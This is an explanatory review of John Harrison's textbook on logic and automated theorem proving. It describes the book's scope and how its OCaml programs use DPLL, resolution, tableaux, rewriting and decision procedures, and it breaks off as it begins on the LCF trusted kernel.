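# John Harrison's "Handbook of Practical Logic and Automated Reasoning" (2009)

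## What the book covers and what it leaves out

John Harrison's *Handbook of Practical Logic and Automated Reasoning* is a textbook that teaches mathematical logic and automated reasoning together. Automated reasoning is the use of computer programs to carry out formal deductive inference, with or without human guidance. Cambridge University Press published the book in print on 12 March 2009 and online that September. It has 681 pages, and every proof method in it comes with working code in OCaml, a functional programming language descended from ML. In his *Book announcement* (2009), sent to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Harrison wrote that the book aims to survey the central results of automated theorem proving and to serve as a basic introduction to mathematical logic.

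Harrison was then a Principal Engineer at Intel in Portland, Oregon. According to the publisher's notice of the book, he specialised in formal verification, theorem proving and floating-point arithmetic. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a chip or program behaves correctly on all possible inputs, something testing can almost never establish. Intel had reason to care about this because an error in the division instruction of some early Pentium processors cost it about $500 million in 1994–95, as Harrison recalls in the lecture notes *Formal verification*. A manufacturer often cannot patch a hardware error once the chips have shipped.

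Harrison also wrote HOL Light, a full-scale proof assistant, which is a program in which a person guides a proof and the machine checks every step. The prover that readers build in the book is a different and much smaller program. Freek Wiedijk, reviewing the book in the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* in 2012, warned readers not to confuse the two. HOL Light works in higher-order logic, while the book's prover works in first-order logic, a weaker language. Harrison says on the download page for the book's code that the code is not meant to be efficient and is unlikely to be much use for serious applications.

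In *An OCaml-based automated theorem-proving textbook* (2009), slides for a programmers' group in Portland, Harrison explained why he wrote another logic book. He thought most existing books on theorem proving resembled either Chang and Lee's *Symbolic Logic and Mechanical Theorem Proving* or Gordon and Melham's *Introduction to HOL*. The first, in his view, was excellent but somewhat dated. It dealt mainly with resolution, one method of searching for proofs, and had nothing on procedures for deciding questions of arithmetic. The second was a fine manual for a single system but had little on how that system worked inside. He thought almost no textbook covered a wide range of the subject without requiring a lot of prior knowledge.

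Harrison is making the case for his own book, but it holds up fairly well. His lecture notes recommend two recent works that treat decision procedures at length, Bradley and Manna (2007) and Kroening and Strichman (2008), so the arithmetic half of the gap was already closing, but a book with Harrison's breadth was still missing. Jacques Carette (2011), reviewing the book in the *Journal of Functional Programming*, described a similar gap. He found plenty of logic textbooks and plenty of user guides to reasoning tools, but very little on how to go from the logic to designing a tool.

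### Reasoning as calculation

The book's epigraph comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reason is nothing but reckoning. Chapter 1 then turns to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who saw that reasoning by calculation would need a universal language for expressing any claim precisely and a calculus for deciding whether a claim in that language is true. Disputants would then say "calculemus" ("let us calculate") instead of arguing. Leibniz made almost no progress on this in practice. Harrison thinks he was far too ambitious in wanting a language for all of human thought, and that progress came from extending the notation mathematicians already had.

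George Boole extended algebra to logic in 1847. He let letters stand for statements instead of numbers, with 1 for true and 0 for false, wrote *pq* for "p and q" and *p* + *q* for "p or q", and found that much of school algebra still worked. The order of multiplication makes no difference, and 0 times anything is 0, because "something false, and p" is false whatever p is. Logic adds one law, *p*² = *p*, because "p and p" is equivalent to p. By 1870 William Stanley Jevons had built a piano-like machine that performed some of these calculations.

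Anyone who calculates with symbols has to distinguish them from what they stand for. A child who adds 179 and 46 digit by digit follows rules about marks on paper and can forget what the marks mean. The rules can be trusted because someone has shown that following them gives the correct sum. Logicians call the rules about marks syntax and the meanings semantics, and most of the field's basic vocabulary describes how the two are related.

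### The basic vocabulary

Logical reasoning depends on form alone. "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal" stays correct whatever nouns one puts in. Harrison contrasts it with "All Athenians are Greek; Socrates is an Athenian; therefore Socrates is mortal". The conclusion is true, but the argument is not logically valid, because the same form with "beardless" in place of "mortal" can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Adding the hidden premise that all Greeks are mortal makes the argument valid.

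*Propositional logic* deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", as in "if p and q, then p or q". It cannot capture the argument about Socrates, because it represents "all men are mortal" as a single letter with no internal structure. *First-order logic* adds objects, functions, relations and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The premise can then be written as ∀x. Man(x) ⇒ Mortal(x), meaning that for every x, if x is a man then x is mortal.

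An *interpretation* gives symbols their meaning. In propositional logic, it makes each letter true or false. In first-order logic, it specifies a collection of objects for the variables to range over and a meaning for each function and relation symbol. For example, ∀x. ∃y. y < x means "for everything there is something smaller", which is true over the integers but false over the natural numbers, because no natural number is less than 0. The formula is therefore *satisfiable*, meaning true under at least one interpretation, but not *valid*, meaning true under every interpretation. "p or not p" is valid. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so many provers prove a statement by assuming its negation and looking for a contradiction.

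A proof system is a set of starting formulas and rules for deriving further formulas by their shape. It is *sound* if everything it derives is valid. A rule that turned "if it has just rained, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is wet, it has just rained" would be unsound, since a burst pipe also wets the ground. The system is *complete* if it can derive every valid formula. A system with no rules and "p or not p" as its only starting formula would be sound but incomplete, because it derives only that formula.

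Logicians also use "complete" in a second sense, for a theory, such as the consequences of some axioms of arithmetic. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, either the sentence or its negation follows from the axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Harrison covers in Chapter 7, is about completeness in this second sense. The usual proof systems for first-order logic are complete in the first sense.

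A class of questions is *decidable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no. Validity in propositional logic is decidable because a program can try every combination of true and false for the letters in a formula. Three letters give 2³ = 8 combinations, but a hundred give about 10³⁰, so Chapter 2 goes on to other methods. Validity in first-order logic is only *semi-decidable*. A good program will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever on one that is not valid.

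For example, suppose someone asks a program to prove that every strict ordering has an object with nothing above it. The claim is false, since the natural numbers have no largest member. The program assumes the opposite of the claim and searches for a contradiction. It takes an object, then an object above that one, then another above that. It never finds a contradiction or runs out of objects, so a simple search can never stop and answer no.

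These facts explain why the book has three kinds of program. One is *proof search*, which finds a proof if one exists but may never stop if none does. *An overview of automated reasoning* (Harrison, 2014) gives a puzzle by Łoś as a typical success. Suppose P and Q are transitive relations (if P links a to b and b to c, it links a to c, and likewise for Q), Q is also symmetric, and at least one of the two holds between any two objects. Then either P holds between all pairs or Q does. Harrison remarks that most people take longer to solve this than the automatic provers do.

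A *decision procedure* always stops with the right answer for any formula in a restricted class. For example, a procedure for whole-number arithmetic without multiplication of variables can confirm that if x − 1 < n, and x is not less than n, then x = n. With an *interactive prover*, a person plans the proof. They might choose to prove a statement about all natural numbers by induction, and hand the small steps to one of the automatic methods. Harrison said in a 2014 talk that the person is needed because most interesting problems fall outside any practical decidable class, and pure search is not feasible once the background includes something like set theory.

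### The seven chapters

Wiedijk rightly called the table of contents "deceptively simple", since each chapter title covers a great deal. The chapters address roughly the following questions.

1. *Introduction.* What is logical reasoning, and how can a program read, store and print a formula?
2. *Propositional logic.* How can a machine tell whether a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" is always true, and do so faster than by trying every case?
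3. *First-order logic.* How can a program find proofs about "all" and "some", when there may be infinitely many objects to try?
4. *Equality.* How should a prover handle "=", which lets it replace any term by an equal one and so multiplies the possible steps?
5. *Decidable problems.* For which kinds of formula is there a procedure that always answers? The cases run from Aristotle's syllogisms to the integers, the real and complex numbers, and geometry.
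6. *Interactive theorem proving.* How can a person and a machine build a proof together, and what makes the result trustworthy?
7. *Limitations.* What can no such program do? Here are the theorems of Tarski, Gödel and Church.
8. *Appendices.* What mathematics does the reader need, how does OCaml work, and how does the code for parsing and printing formulas work?

The book's order takes some getting used to. A conventional logic course introduces the meaning of first-order formulas and a system of proof rules close together, but Harrison explains the meaning in Chapter 3 and does not introduce the rules until Chapter 6, about three hundred pages later, because the search methods in between can be justified from the meaning alone. Wiedijk found all the standard theory present but scattered. He also thought the few pages on natural deduction and sequent calculus, two widely used styles of formal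 proof, were perhaps too brief for readers new to them.

Carette granted that the selection "might seem somewhat eclectic". Purists had long separated decision procedures, which are concerned with fast computation, from interactive proving, which is concerned with proofs in which a machine checks every inference. He thought that reading the whole book justifies having both. Harrison's account of practice supports this view, since a person working in an interactive prover needs the automatic methods for the dull parts.

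### What the preface rules out

The preface limits "reasoning" to formal deduction, which excludes drawing conclusions from observed data, though people once counted that as part of logic too. The book uses classical, one-sorted, first-order logic throughout. "Classical" means that every statement is either true or false. "One-sorted" means that all variables range over a single collection of objects, so a formula about both people and numbers needs conditions such as "if x is a person".

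Harrison leaves out several large subjects, among them model checking, which explores a system's possible states to see whether a property always holds, and the automation of proofs by induction. He also leaves out modal logic, which deals with notions such as necessity and possibility, and intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "p or not p" as a general law. The book does not cover type theory, which assigns a type to every expression and underlies a number of proof assistants, or higher-order logic, which allows quantifiers over properties as well as objects, as in "every property that holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of all natural numbers".

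The last omission is the surprising one, coming from the author of HOL Light. By Wiedijk's account higher-order logic gets a brief mention on page 122 and nothing more. Harrison had drawn the line in a similar place before. In a 2007 summer-school course, *Automated and Interactive Theorem Proving*, he skipped higher-order logic as "my own interest but off the main topic", and skipped model checking because other lecturers were covering it. (He also skipped undecidability and incompleteness, for lack of time. The book has a whole chapter on them.)

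Harrison argues in the preface that one coherent setting is enough to display most of the central methods. Wiedijk's reading supports him, since almost all the interesting automation can apparently be presented in first-order logic. A technical point also favours first-order logic. Validity in higher-order logic is not even semi-decidable, so no program could be guaranteed to find a proof of every valid formula, and the search methods of Chapter 3 are built around that guarantee.

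The book's restricted scope is still a drawback, particularly for engineers who, like Harrison, verify hardware. In his lecture notes on verification, Harrison counts model checking among the most important techniques in the field, but the book doesn't teach it, so these readers will have to learn it elsewhere. Carette wished for a second book that would treat higher-order logic in the same way.

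Carette also objected to the title. He called the book "not a handbook at all, but rather a proper textbook", and said the title gives a disingenuous impression. Wiedijk didn't mind the word "handbook" and used it himself. Carette's complaint seems right about the book's structure, since the chapters depend on one another and reuse each other's code, but the 37 pages of references make it somewhat useful to consult. Cambridge University Press presents it as both a reference and a place to learn the fundamentals.

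## How the book's programs search for proofs

Most of the provers in Chapters 2 to 4 work by contradiction. They start by negating the formula to be proved and turning the result into clauses, which must all be true together. A clause is a list of *literals* joined by "or", such as "p or not q", where a literal is an atomic statement or its negation. The *empty clause*, which has no literals, can never be true, so a program that derives it has found a contradiction and completed the proof.

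Turning a formula into clauses by multiplying out, as in school algebra, can make it much longer. For example, "p or (q and r)" becomes the two clauses "p or q" and "p or r", but ten pairs of the form "p and q", joined by "or", become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses. Harrison avoids this by naming parts of the formula. For "(p or (q and not r)) and s", the program introduces a new letter a to stand for "q and not r". The main formula then becomes the clauses "p or a" and "s", and three more short clauses define a. The result is only a few times as long as the original and is satisfiable exactly when the original is, though the two are not equivalent because the result contains a new letter.

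### Davis–Putnam and DPLL

The procedure for testing clauses that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960 starts with two simplifications. If a clause consists of the single literal p, then p must be true, so the program deletes every clause containing p and removes "not p" from the rest. If a letter appears only unnegated, or only negated, the program can safely give it the value that makes every clause containing it true, and delete those clauses.

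When neither simplification applies, Davis–Putnam removes a letter, p. It pairs each clause "p or C" with each clause "not p or D" and adds "C or D". This step, called *resolution*, is sound because C must be true if p is false, and D must be true if p is true. The program then discards every clause that contains p or "not p".

Take these four clauses, writing ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

p ∨ q,  ¬p ∨ q,  ¬q ∨ r,  ¬q ∨ ¬r

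No clause has a single literal, and every letter appears both with and without negation, so the program has to eliminate a letter. The book's code picks one whose removal adds the fewest clauses, here p or r. Eliminating p turns the first two clauses into "q or q", which is q. Since q must then be true, the last two clauses shrink to r and ¬r. Using r to simplify ¬r leaves the empty clause, so the four clauses are unsatisfiable.

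This method can use too much memory. If ten clauses contain p and ten contain ¬p, eliminating p can replace those twenty clauses with a hundred. Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland had this problem on the computers of the time, and in 1962 they replaced the elimination step with a guess. Their version, now called DPLL, assumes some letter is true and simplifies the clauses. If that leads to a contradiction, it goes back and assumes the letter is false.

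On the same four clauses, the book's DPLL code splits on q, the letter that occurs most often. If q is true, the first two clauses disappear and the others shrink to r and ¬r, a contradiction. If q is false, the last two disappear and the others shrink to p and ¬p, also a contradiction. Both guesses fail, so the clauses are unsatisfiable. DPLL never accumulates many new clauses, but it may have to explore two branches at every guess.

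Many of those branches repeat work. Suppose a program has guessed that p₁ to p₁₀ are all true, and the clauses include ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₁₀ ∨ p₁₁ and ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₁₀ ∨ ¬p₁₁. It reaches a contradiction that depends only on p₁ and p₁₀. Plain DPLL doesn't keep track of this dependence, and may reach the same contradiction again for each of the other 255 settings of p₂ to p₉. An improved version jumps back past the irrelevant guesses (*backjumping*) and adds the clause ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₁₀ (*clause learning*), which stops it from trying that combination again.

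Harrison tests the improvements on a formula that is valid exactly when 101 is prime, and reports a speed-up of about four times. Calculemus' *DP Module*, part of a documented F# version of the book's code, gives timings of 130 seconds without the improvements and 37 seconds with them. Harrison acknowledges that his version of backjumping is simple.

Worrell (2024), in *The DPLL Algorithm*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, says that DPLL underlies most modern satisfiability solvers, but that practical ones appeared only from the mid-1990s, as a result of clause learning and similar enhancements. In his 2007 summer-school lectures, Harrison also credited their success to careful attention to low-level details, such as how a computer's memory is organised, which the book's purely functional code can't show.

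Chapter 2 also covers Stålmarck's method and binary decision diagrams. Stålmarck's method splits on a letter too, but it keeps the conclusions both branches share and carries them back to the main problem, which reduces the need to nest guesses. A *binary decision diagram* represents the whole formula as a graph of true-or-false questions about its letters, asked in a fixed order and with identical parts merged, so a valid formula shrinks to the single node "true". Some formulas, including those that describe multiplication circuits, produce enormous diagrams whatever the order.

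### From "for all" to particular cases

First-order formulas have quantifiers, and the program first removes the "there exists" ones. Suppose a formula says that for every x there exists a y such that P(x, y). *Skolemization* introduces a new function f that gives such a y for each x, and replaces the formula with "for all x, P(x, f(x))". As with the new letters in propositional logic, this preserves satisfiability, which is enough for a proof by contradiction. Only "for all" quantifiers remain, so the program can drop them and treat every variable as universally quantified.

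The formula still covers every object, and there may be infinitely many, but Herbrand's theorem makes the problem manageable. Replacing a clause's variables with terms that contain no variables, such as c or f(f(c)), gives a *ground instance* of the clause. The theorem implies that a set of clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when some finite set of its ground instances is unsatisfiable, with each atomic statement treated as a plain letter. So a program can list ground instances one after another and test the growing list with a propositional method. The earliest provers did this, and Davis and Putnam developed their procedure to do the testing.

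Harrison's lectures illustrate this with the "drinker's principle", that there is someone such that, if that person drinks, everyone drinks. Its negation is that for every x there is a y such that x drinks and y doesn't. After Skolemization this becomes "D(x) and not D(f(x))". Putting c for x gives "D(c) and not D(f(c))", which is satisfiable. Putting f(c) for x gives "D(f(c)) and not D(f(f(c)))". These two instances contradict each other on D(f(c)), so they are enough to prove the principle.

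Listing instances blindly is impractical on harder problems, since most instances have nothing to do with the proof. Ben Lynn's web tutorial *First-order logic*, which reworks Chapters 2 and 3 in Haskell, gives a small example. P(F(x), G(A)) contradicts ¬P(F(B), y) if x is B and y is G(A). *Unification* calculates these values directly, instead of trying instances until the right pair turns up.

To unify two terms, the program compares them from the outside in. If both start with the same function, it compares their arguments. If they start with different functions, unification fails. If one of them is a variable, the program sets that variable to the other term, unless the variable occurs inside that term. For example, x and f(y) unify by setting x to f(y), but y and f(y) do not, because y would have to contain itself. When two terms can be made equal, the program finds the most general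 way to do so, which leaves every other choice open. In the first example, it sets x to f(y) rather than f(c), so y can still be set to any term.

### Resolution and the rich grandfather

Unification turns the elimination step of Davis–Putnam into a method for first-order logic. Two clauses can be resolved if a literal in one unifies with the negation of a literal in the other, even if they don't contain exactly p and ¬p. In the Manchester lecture slides *Automated Reasoning, Part II*, Schmidt calls resolution clearly inferior to DPLL for propositional problems but points out that, unlike DPLL, it extends easily to clauses with variables.

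A puzzle about families shows how the proof search works. The premise is that everyone who is not rich has a rich father, and the goal is to prove that some rich person has a rich paternal grandfather. If r(x) means "x is rich" and f(x) is the father of x, the premise becomes clause 1 below, and the negated conclusion becomes clause 2.

1. r(x) ∨ r(f(x)). Everyone is rich or has a rich father.
2. ¬r(y) ∨ ¬r(f(f(y))). Nobody is both rich and the grandchild of a rich grandfather.
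3. r(f(x)) ∨ ¬r(f(f(x))). This follows from 1 and 2 by setting y to x and cancelling r(x) against ¬r(x).
4. r(f(x)). Clause 1 with f(x) in place of x is r(f(x)) ∨ r(f(f(x))). Resolving it with 3 cancels r(f(f(x))) and leaves r(f(x)) twice, which counts once.
5. ¬r(f(f(f(x)))). This follows from 4 and 2 by setting y to f(x).
6. The empty clause. Clause 4 with f(f(x)) in place of x is r(f(f(f(x)))), which contradicts 5.

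The same argument can be put in words. Suppose somebody's father is not rich. Then that person is rich, by the premise, and so is the father's own father. That makes a rich person with a rich grandfather, which clause 2 rules out. So every father is rich. But any father's grandfather is also somebody's father, so he is rich too, and clause 2 fails again. (The proof takes for granted that everyone has a father, which is built into using a function f.)

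The key step is clause 4, which holds for every x. Resolution uses it twice, once for a father and once for that father's grandfather. A program that worked only with ground instances would need seven, four of clause 1 and three of clause 2.

### Local and global search

Harrison's Cambridge lecture slides, *Automated Reasoning* (1997), describe resolution as "bottom-up, local" and its main rival, model elimination, as "top-down, global". "Bottom-up" means that resolution works forward from the clauses it has, without being directed at a particular goal. "Local" means that each derived clause stands on its own. For example, setting y to f(x) in step 5 doesn't change clause 2, which remains available for any other y. A resolution prover therefore never has to undo a step, but it accumulates clauses, most of them useless. Two sections of Chapter 3 cover ways to discard redundant clauses and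 restrict which ones to combine.

The tableau method is global, meaning that a value chosen for a variable applies on every branch of the proof. Calculemus' *Tableaux Module* describes the book's version rule by rule. Given "A and B", the program assumes both. Given "A or B", it opens two branches and has to find a contradiction on each. Given "for all x, A", it replaces x with a new variable and moves the original formula to the back of the queue, in case it needs another copy. Given a literal, it looks for an earlier literal on the same branch that contradicts it after unification.

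Each new variable stands for one unknown object throughout the search. If the program sets a variable to c to close one branch, that variable is c on every other branch too, which may make one of them impossible to close. The program then has to backtrack. It also has to limit the number of new variables, because otherwise it could copy the same formula forever. The limit starts at 0 and rises by one each time the search fails.

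*Model elimination* works backward from a goal. It turns each clause into rules for proving goals. For example, P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R gives the rule "to prove P, prove ¬Q and R", and similar rules for Q and ¬R. The program finds a rule that would prove the current goal and makes that rule's conditions the new goals. The programming language Prolog runs in nearly the same way. The main difference is that model elimination may also treat a goal as proved if it is the negation of an earlier goal that led to it.

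This extra rule matters in the family puzzle. To contradict clause 2, the program needs a rich person with a rich grandfather, and it tries f(x) as the rich person. Clause 1 reduces the goal r(f(x)) to ¬r(x), clause 2 reduces that to r(f(f(x))), and clause 1 reduces that to ¬r(f(x)), the negation of the original goal. The program may assume ¬r(f(x)), because if it is false, the original goal is already true.

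The program then has to show that the grandfather of f(x) is rich, so it repeats the same four steps with f(f(x)) in place of x. Resolution had proved r(f(x)) just once, for every x. Model elimination uses less memory and works only toward its goal, but it proves the same thing repeatedly. In 1997 Harrison named Otter, a resolution prover, and SETHEO, a model elimination prover, as probably the most powerful first-order provers of the day.

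In *Programming and Verifying a Declarative First-Order Prover in Isabelle/HOL*, Jensen, Larsen and colleagues (2018) translated one of Harrison's tableau provers into Standard ML. They used the version that he rebuilds on a trusted kernel in Chapter 6, and they report that it finds the puzzle's proof "almost instantaneously".

Harrison also tried the program on a well-known set of test problems by Francis Jeffry Pelletier. It proved all but three of the first 46. One of the three unsolved problems looks trivial to a person. Q(x, y) is defined to mean that P relates exactly the same objects to x as to y, and the task is to prove that Q is symmetric.

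Another of the three, known as Andrews's challenge, consists of many nested "if and only if" statements. A second tableau program in the book can prove it thanks to a simple change: it splits a problem into independent parts before it starts. Calculemus shows the F# version of this program splitting Andrews's challenge into 32 parts and proving each with at most six new variables.

### Equality

None of these methods has built-in rules for "=", but one can add them as axioms. The basic axioms are that everything equals itself, that x = y implies y = x, and that x = y and y = z together imply x = z. For each function f there is also an axiom that x = y implies f(x) = f(y), and each relation needs a similar one. These axioms are logically sufficient but work badly in practice. They apply to almost any terms, so a program can keep combining them with each other and with every equation it finds,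 producing endless true equations that don't help the proof.

The equality axioms also make short arguments long. For example, a person can see that x = y implies f(y) + f(f(x)) = f(x) + f(f(y)) by replacing y with x throughout. A program using the axioms has to derive f(x) = f(y), then f(f(x)) = f(f(y)), reverse the first equation, and apply the axiom for addition. Chapter 4 presents several better ways to handle equality.

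*Congruence closure* works on equations without variables. The program sorts the terms in the problem into groups of equal terms. Whenever two terms fall into the same group, it merges the groups of any larger terms that differ only in those two. For example, if applying f to c three times gives c, and so does applying it five times, then f(c) = c. The first three of the five applications give c, so five applications give the same result as two, and two applications therefore give c. Three applications then give the same result as one, so f(c) = c. The procedure always stops because it considers only the finitely many terms in the problem.

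A program can use equations with variables as one-way rules. For instance, the rule 1 · x → x simplifies 1 · (a · b) to a · b. *Rewriting* means applying such rules until none applies. If rewriting always stops, and always gives the same result in whatever order the rules are applied, the program can decide whether any equation follows from the rules. It simplifies both sides and checks whether they are identical.

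The usual axioms for a group, a basic structure in algebra, fail the requirement of a single result. Write i(x) for the inverse of x, and take these three rules:

(x · y) · z → x · (y · z),  1 · x → x,  i(x) · x → 1

The term (i(x) · x) · y can be simplified in two ways. The first rule gives i(x) · (x · y), which no rule can simplify further. The third rule gives 1 · y, which the second reduces to y. The two results are equal in every group, but the rules cannot reduce them to the same term. Two results of this kind, obtained by applying different rules to the same term, form a *critical pair*.

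*Knuth–Bendix completion*, which Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published in 1970, adds the missing rules. The program uses unification to find where the left-hand sides of two rules overlap. It simplifies both sides of each resulting critical pair, and if they still differ, it adds a new rule. Here the new rule is i(x) · (x · y) → y. The program then looks for overlaps with that rule, and so on. For groups the process ends with ten rules, which Harrison lists in his lectures. They include x · 1 → x and x · i(x) → 1, which need proof because the original axioms put 1 and i(x) only on the left. They also include i(x · y) → i(y) · i(x) and i(i(x)) → x. With the ten rules, a program can simplify i(x · i(y)) to y · i(x), and can decide whether any proposed equation holds in all groups.

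Completion can keep producing new rules forever, or get stuck on an equation it cannot turn into a one-way rule. The standard example is x · y = y · x, which as a rule would turn a · b into b · a and back again forever. The programmer Philip Zucker says in a blog post on completion that this failure is why the method falls slightly short of a complete prover for equations. Later versions avoid it by using such an equation only on terms where it makes progress.

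*Paramodulation* adds equality reasoning to resolution, and it works even when an equation is only one of several alternatives in a clause. From "q or f(a) = b" and "P(f(x))" it derives "q or P(b)", by setting x to a and replacing f(a) with b. This handles substitution in one step, but without restrictions a program can substitute almost anywhere and in either direction. Harrison says in his lectures that paramodulation works best when an ordering on terms limits the direction of substitution. The book explains orderings for rewriting but leaves out ordered paramodulation. In the preface, Harrison lists it among the subjects he neglected in order to keep the treatment elementary. He gives references to other works that cover it.

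## Decision procedures, the interactive prover and the limits of both

The methods of Chapters 2 to 4 search for proofs that a formula is true under every interpretation. Chapter 5 mostly covers the narrower question of whether a formula is true in one particular structure, such as the integers or the real numbers. Its main tool is *quantifier elimination*, which turns a formula into one that is equivalent within a given theory and has no quantifiers or new variables.

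For example, over the real numbers, "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, the familiar condition from school algebra. Over the complex numbers it is equivalent to "true", because every such equation has a complex solution. The same formula therefore needs a different procedure in each theory. If every variable in a formula is quantified, eliminating the quantifiers leaves only variable-free statements such as 7 < 3, which the program can evaluate.

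The program works from the innermost quantifier outwards and treats "for all x, P" as "there is no x for which P is false". Only the step that removes a single "there exists" changes from theory to theory. That step is easiest for the real numbers with only = and <. "Some z lies between x and y" becomes x < y, and with several bounds, every lower bound must be less than every upper bound. This rule fails for the integers, since 0 < 1 but no integer lies between them.

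### The integers

*Presburger arithmetic* is the theory of the integers with addition and order but no multiplication of variables. (Multiplying by a constant is allowed, since 3x is x + x + x.) "Some integer x has 2x = y" is true exactly when y is even, but no quantifier-free formula built from +, = and < can express that. To eliminate the quantifier, the procedure adds statements of the form "k divides t" for each fixed whole number k ≥ 2, so the example becomes "2 divides y". Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1930 that this theory is decidable.

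Harrison implements a later version, published by Cooper in 1972. Suppose the question is whether some multiple of 3 lies strictly between a and b. If there is one, there is a smallest one, x, so x − 3 is not a solution. Subtracting 3 cannot spoil "x < b" or "3 divides x", so it must have spoiled "a < x". That leaves only a + 1, a + 2 and a + 3 as possible values of x, and the formula becomes:

(a + 1 < b and 3 divides a + 1) or (a + 2 < b and 3 divides a + 2) or (a + 3 < b and 3 divides a + 3)

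A formula without a lower bound may have no smallest solution. In that case the program also considers very large negative values of x. Every comparison involving x has a fixed truth value there, so only remainders matter, and the program needs to test only one number for each possible remainder.

To work with natural numbers instead, the program adds "x ≥ 0" to each quantifier. It can then confirm that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up every amount of 8 cents or more, but not every smaller amount.

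Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that any procedure for Presburger arithmetic takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. The problems that come up in checking programs are usually much easier. Harrison cites a 1977 observation by Pratt that most of them involve only inequalities of the form x ≤ y + c, which a very fast method can solve. He notes that Martin Davis's 1957 program for Presburger's original algorithm was arguably the first logical decision procedure to run on a computer.

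### The complex and real numbers

For the complex numbers, the program reduces each problem to at most one equation, p(x) = 0, and one inequation, q(x) ≠ 0. If there is one of each, it must determine whether some root of p is not a root of q. Every root of p is a root of q exactly when p divides qⁿ, where n is the degree of p. The power allows for repeated roots. For example, (x − 1)² has the same root as x − 1 but divides only the square of x − 1, not x − 1 itself. The program divides qⁿ by p, and whether the remainder is zero depends only on the coefficients, which eliminates x. When the coefficients contain other variables, the program must also consider separately the cases where a leading coefficient is zero.

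This test does not work for the real numbers. No real x satisfies x² + 1 = 0, so every real root of x² + 1 is trivially a root of x + 2, yet x² + 1 divides no power of x + 2. The program instead builds a table of signs. For x² − 3x + 2 and 2x − 3 the table is:

| | x < 1 | x = 1 | between | x = 3/2 | between | x = 2 | x > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 3x + 2 | + | 0 | − | − | − | 0 | + |
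| 2x − 3 | − | − | − | 0 | + | + | + |

No column has two zeros, so the polynomials have no common root. The program can answer any other question about their signs in the same way. It never calculates the roots 1, 3/2 and 2, because it needs only their order.

The program builds the table from simpler polynomials. The derivative of x² − 3x + 2 is 2x − 3, and dividing the first by the second leaves the remainder −1/4. At 3/2, the root of 2x − 3, the quadratic equals this remainder and is therefore negative. It is positive far to the left and far to the right, which the program determines from the sign of the derivative. On each side of 3/2 the quadratic changes sign while its derivative does not, so it crosses zero exactly once. For polynomials of higher degree the program repeats the process, and each round replaces a polynomial with others of lower degree.

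Harrison chose the Cohen–Hörmander algorithm for the reals because it is simple. Lars Hörmander published it in 1983, based on an unpublished manuscript by Paul Cohen. Alfred Tarski had found the first decision procedure for the reals in 1930, but it was hard to understand and very slow. The standard method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which George Collins introduced in the 1970s. It is more efficient, but Harrison leaves it out because he could not present it at an elementary level.

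The book's program can handle only small examples. In principle it could settle open questions about how many spheres can touch another of the same size in a given dimension, but Harrison calls this "completely hopeless" in practice. Even much better programs have had trouble with "x⁴ + px² + qx + r ≥ 0 for all x".

The decision procedure for real arithmetic is still useful for checking a conjecture. Harrison first guesses that ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution exactly when b² ≥ 4ac, and the program returns "false". The guess overlooks the case a = 0, where the equation has no x² term and may have no x term either. When he adds that case, the program returns "true".

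In a more substantial example, Harrison proves that rewriting with the ten rules for groups from Chapter 4 always stops. He gives each term a whole-number value greater than 1, with v(s · t) = v(s)(1 + 2v(t)), v(i(t)) = v(t)² and v(1) = 2. For the rule (x · y) · z → x · (y · z), the left side is worth 2xz more than the right. The program confirms that all ten rules reduce the value, which cannot go down forever because it is always a whole number greater than 1.

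### Gröbner bases and combined theories

Eliminating one quantifier at a time tends to make formulas much larger. *Gröbner bases* avoid this for formulas over the complex numbers in which every quantifier is "for all". Bruno Buchberger developed the method in his 1965 thesis. It treats polynomial equations as rewrite rules and adds missing rules, much as Knuth–Bendix completion does, but unlike completion it always finishes.

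Suppose we want to prove that y² = 0 implies y = 0. The program assumes that y² = 0 and y ≠ 0. It writes the second assumption as zy = 1, where z is a new variable, since a complex number is nonzero exactly when some number multiplied by it gives 1. The rules are y² → 0 and zy → 1. They overlap on zy², which the first rule turns into 0 and the second into y, so the program adds the rule y → 0. This overlaps with zy → 1 on zy, which gives the contradiction 0 = 1.

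The method also proves theorems of geometry, after the program translates them into equations between coordinates. A statement that holds for all complex coordinates also holds for all real ones. The converse can fail, and complex coordinates cannot express that one point lies between two others, but Wu Wen-tsün showed in the 1970s that a surprising number of theorems remain true with complex coordinates.

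Missing assumptions are a more common difficulty. When Harrison runs the program on the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other, it returns "false", because the four corners might lie on one line. It returns "true" once he rules that out. Wu's method, which the book also implements, finds such conditions automatically.

Real problems often mix theories. Take these three equations over the integers, where f could be any function:

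u + 1 = v,  f(u) + 1 = u − 1,  f(v − 1) − 1 = v + 1

A procedure for arithmetic cannot handle f, and congruence closure, from Chapter 4, cannot handle addition. *Nelson–Oppen combination* connects the two by passing equations between them. Here the arithmetic procedure derives v − 1 = u, and congruence closure then derives f(v − 1) = f(u). But f(v − 1) = v + 2 = u + 3 and f(u) = u − 2, so the arithmetic procedure finds a contradiction.

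The method applies to formulas without quantifiers, and the theories must share no symbols except "=". It also needs case splits for the integers, because 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 implies that x is 1 or 2 but doesn't determine which. Practical solvers such as Yices also use the method. Harrison's *Errata for "Handbook of Practical Logic and Automated Reasoning"* corrects the book's statement that Yices uses a rival method.

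### A small trusted kernel

All these programs are complicated enough to contain bugs, and a bug could make one of them accept a false formula. Chapter 6 presents a prover in the LCF style, named after a system that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. The prover has a data type for theorems, and OCaml's type checker ensures that only a small *kernel* of code can create objects of that type. The rest of the prover can be as elaborate as one likes, but it must call the kernel to obtain a theorem.

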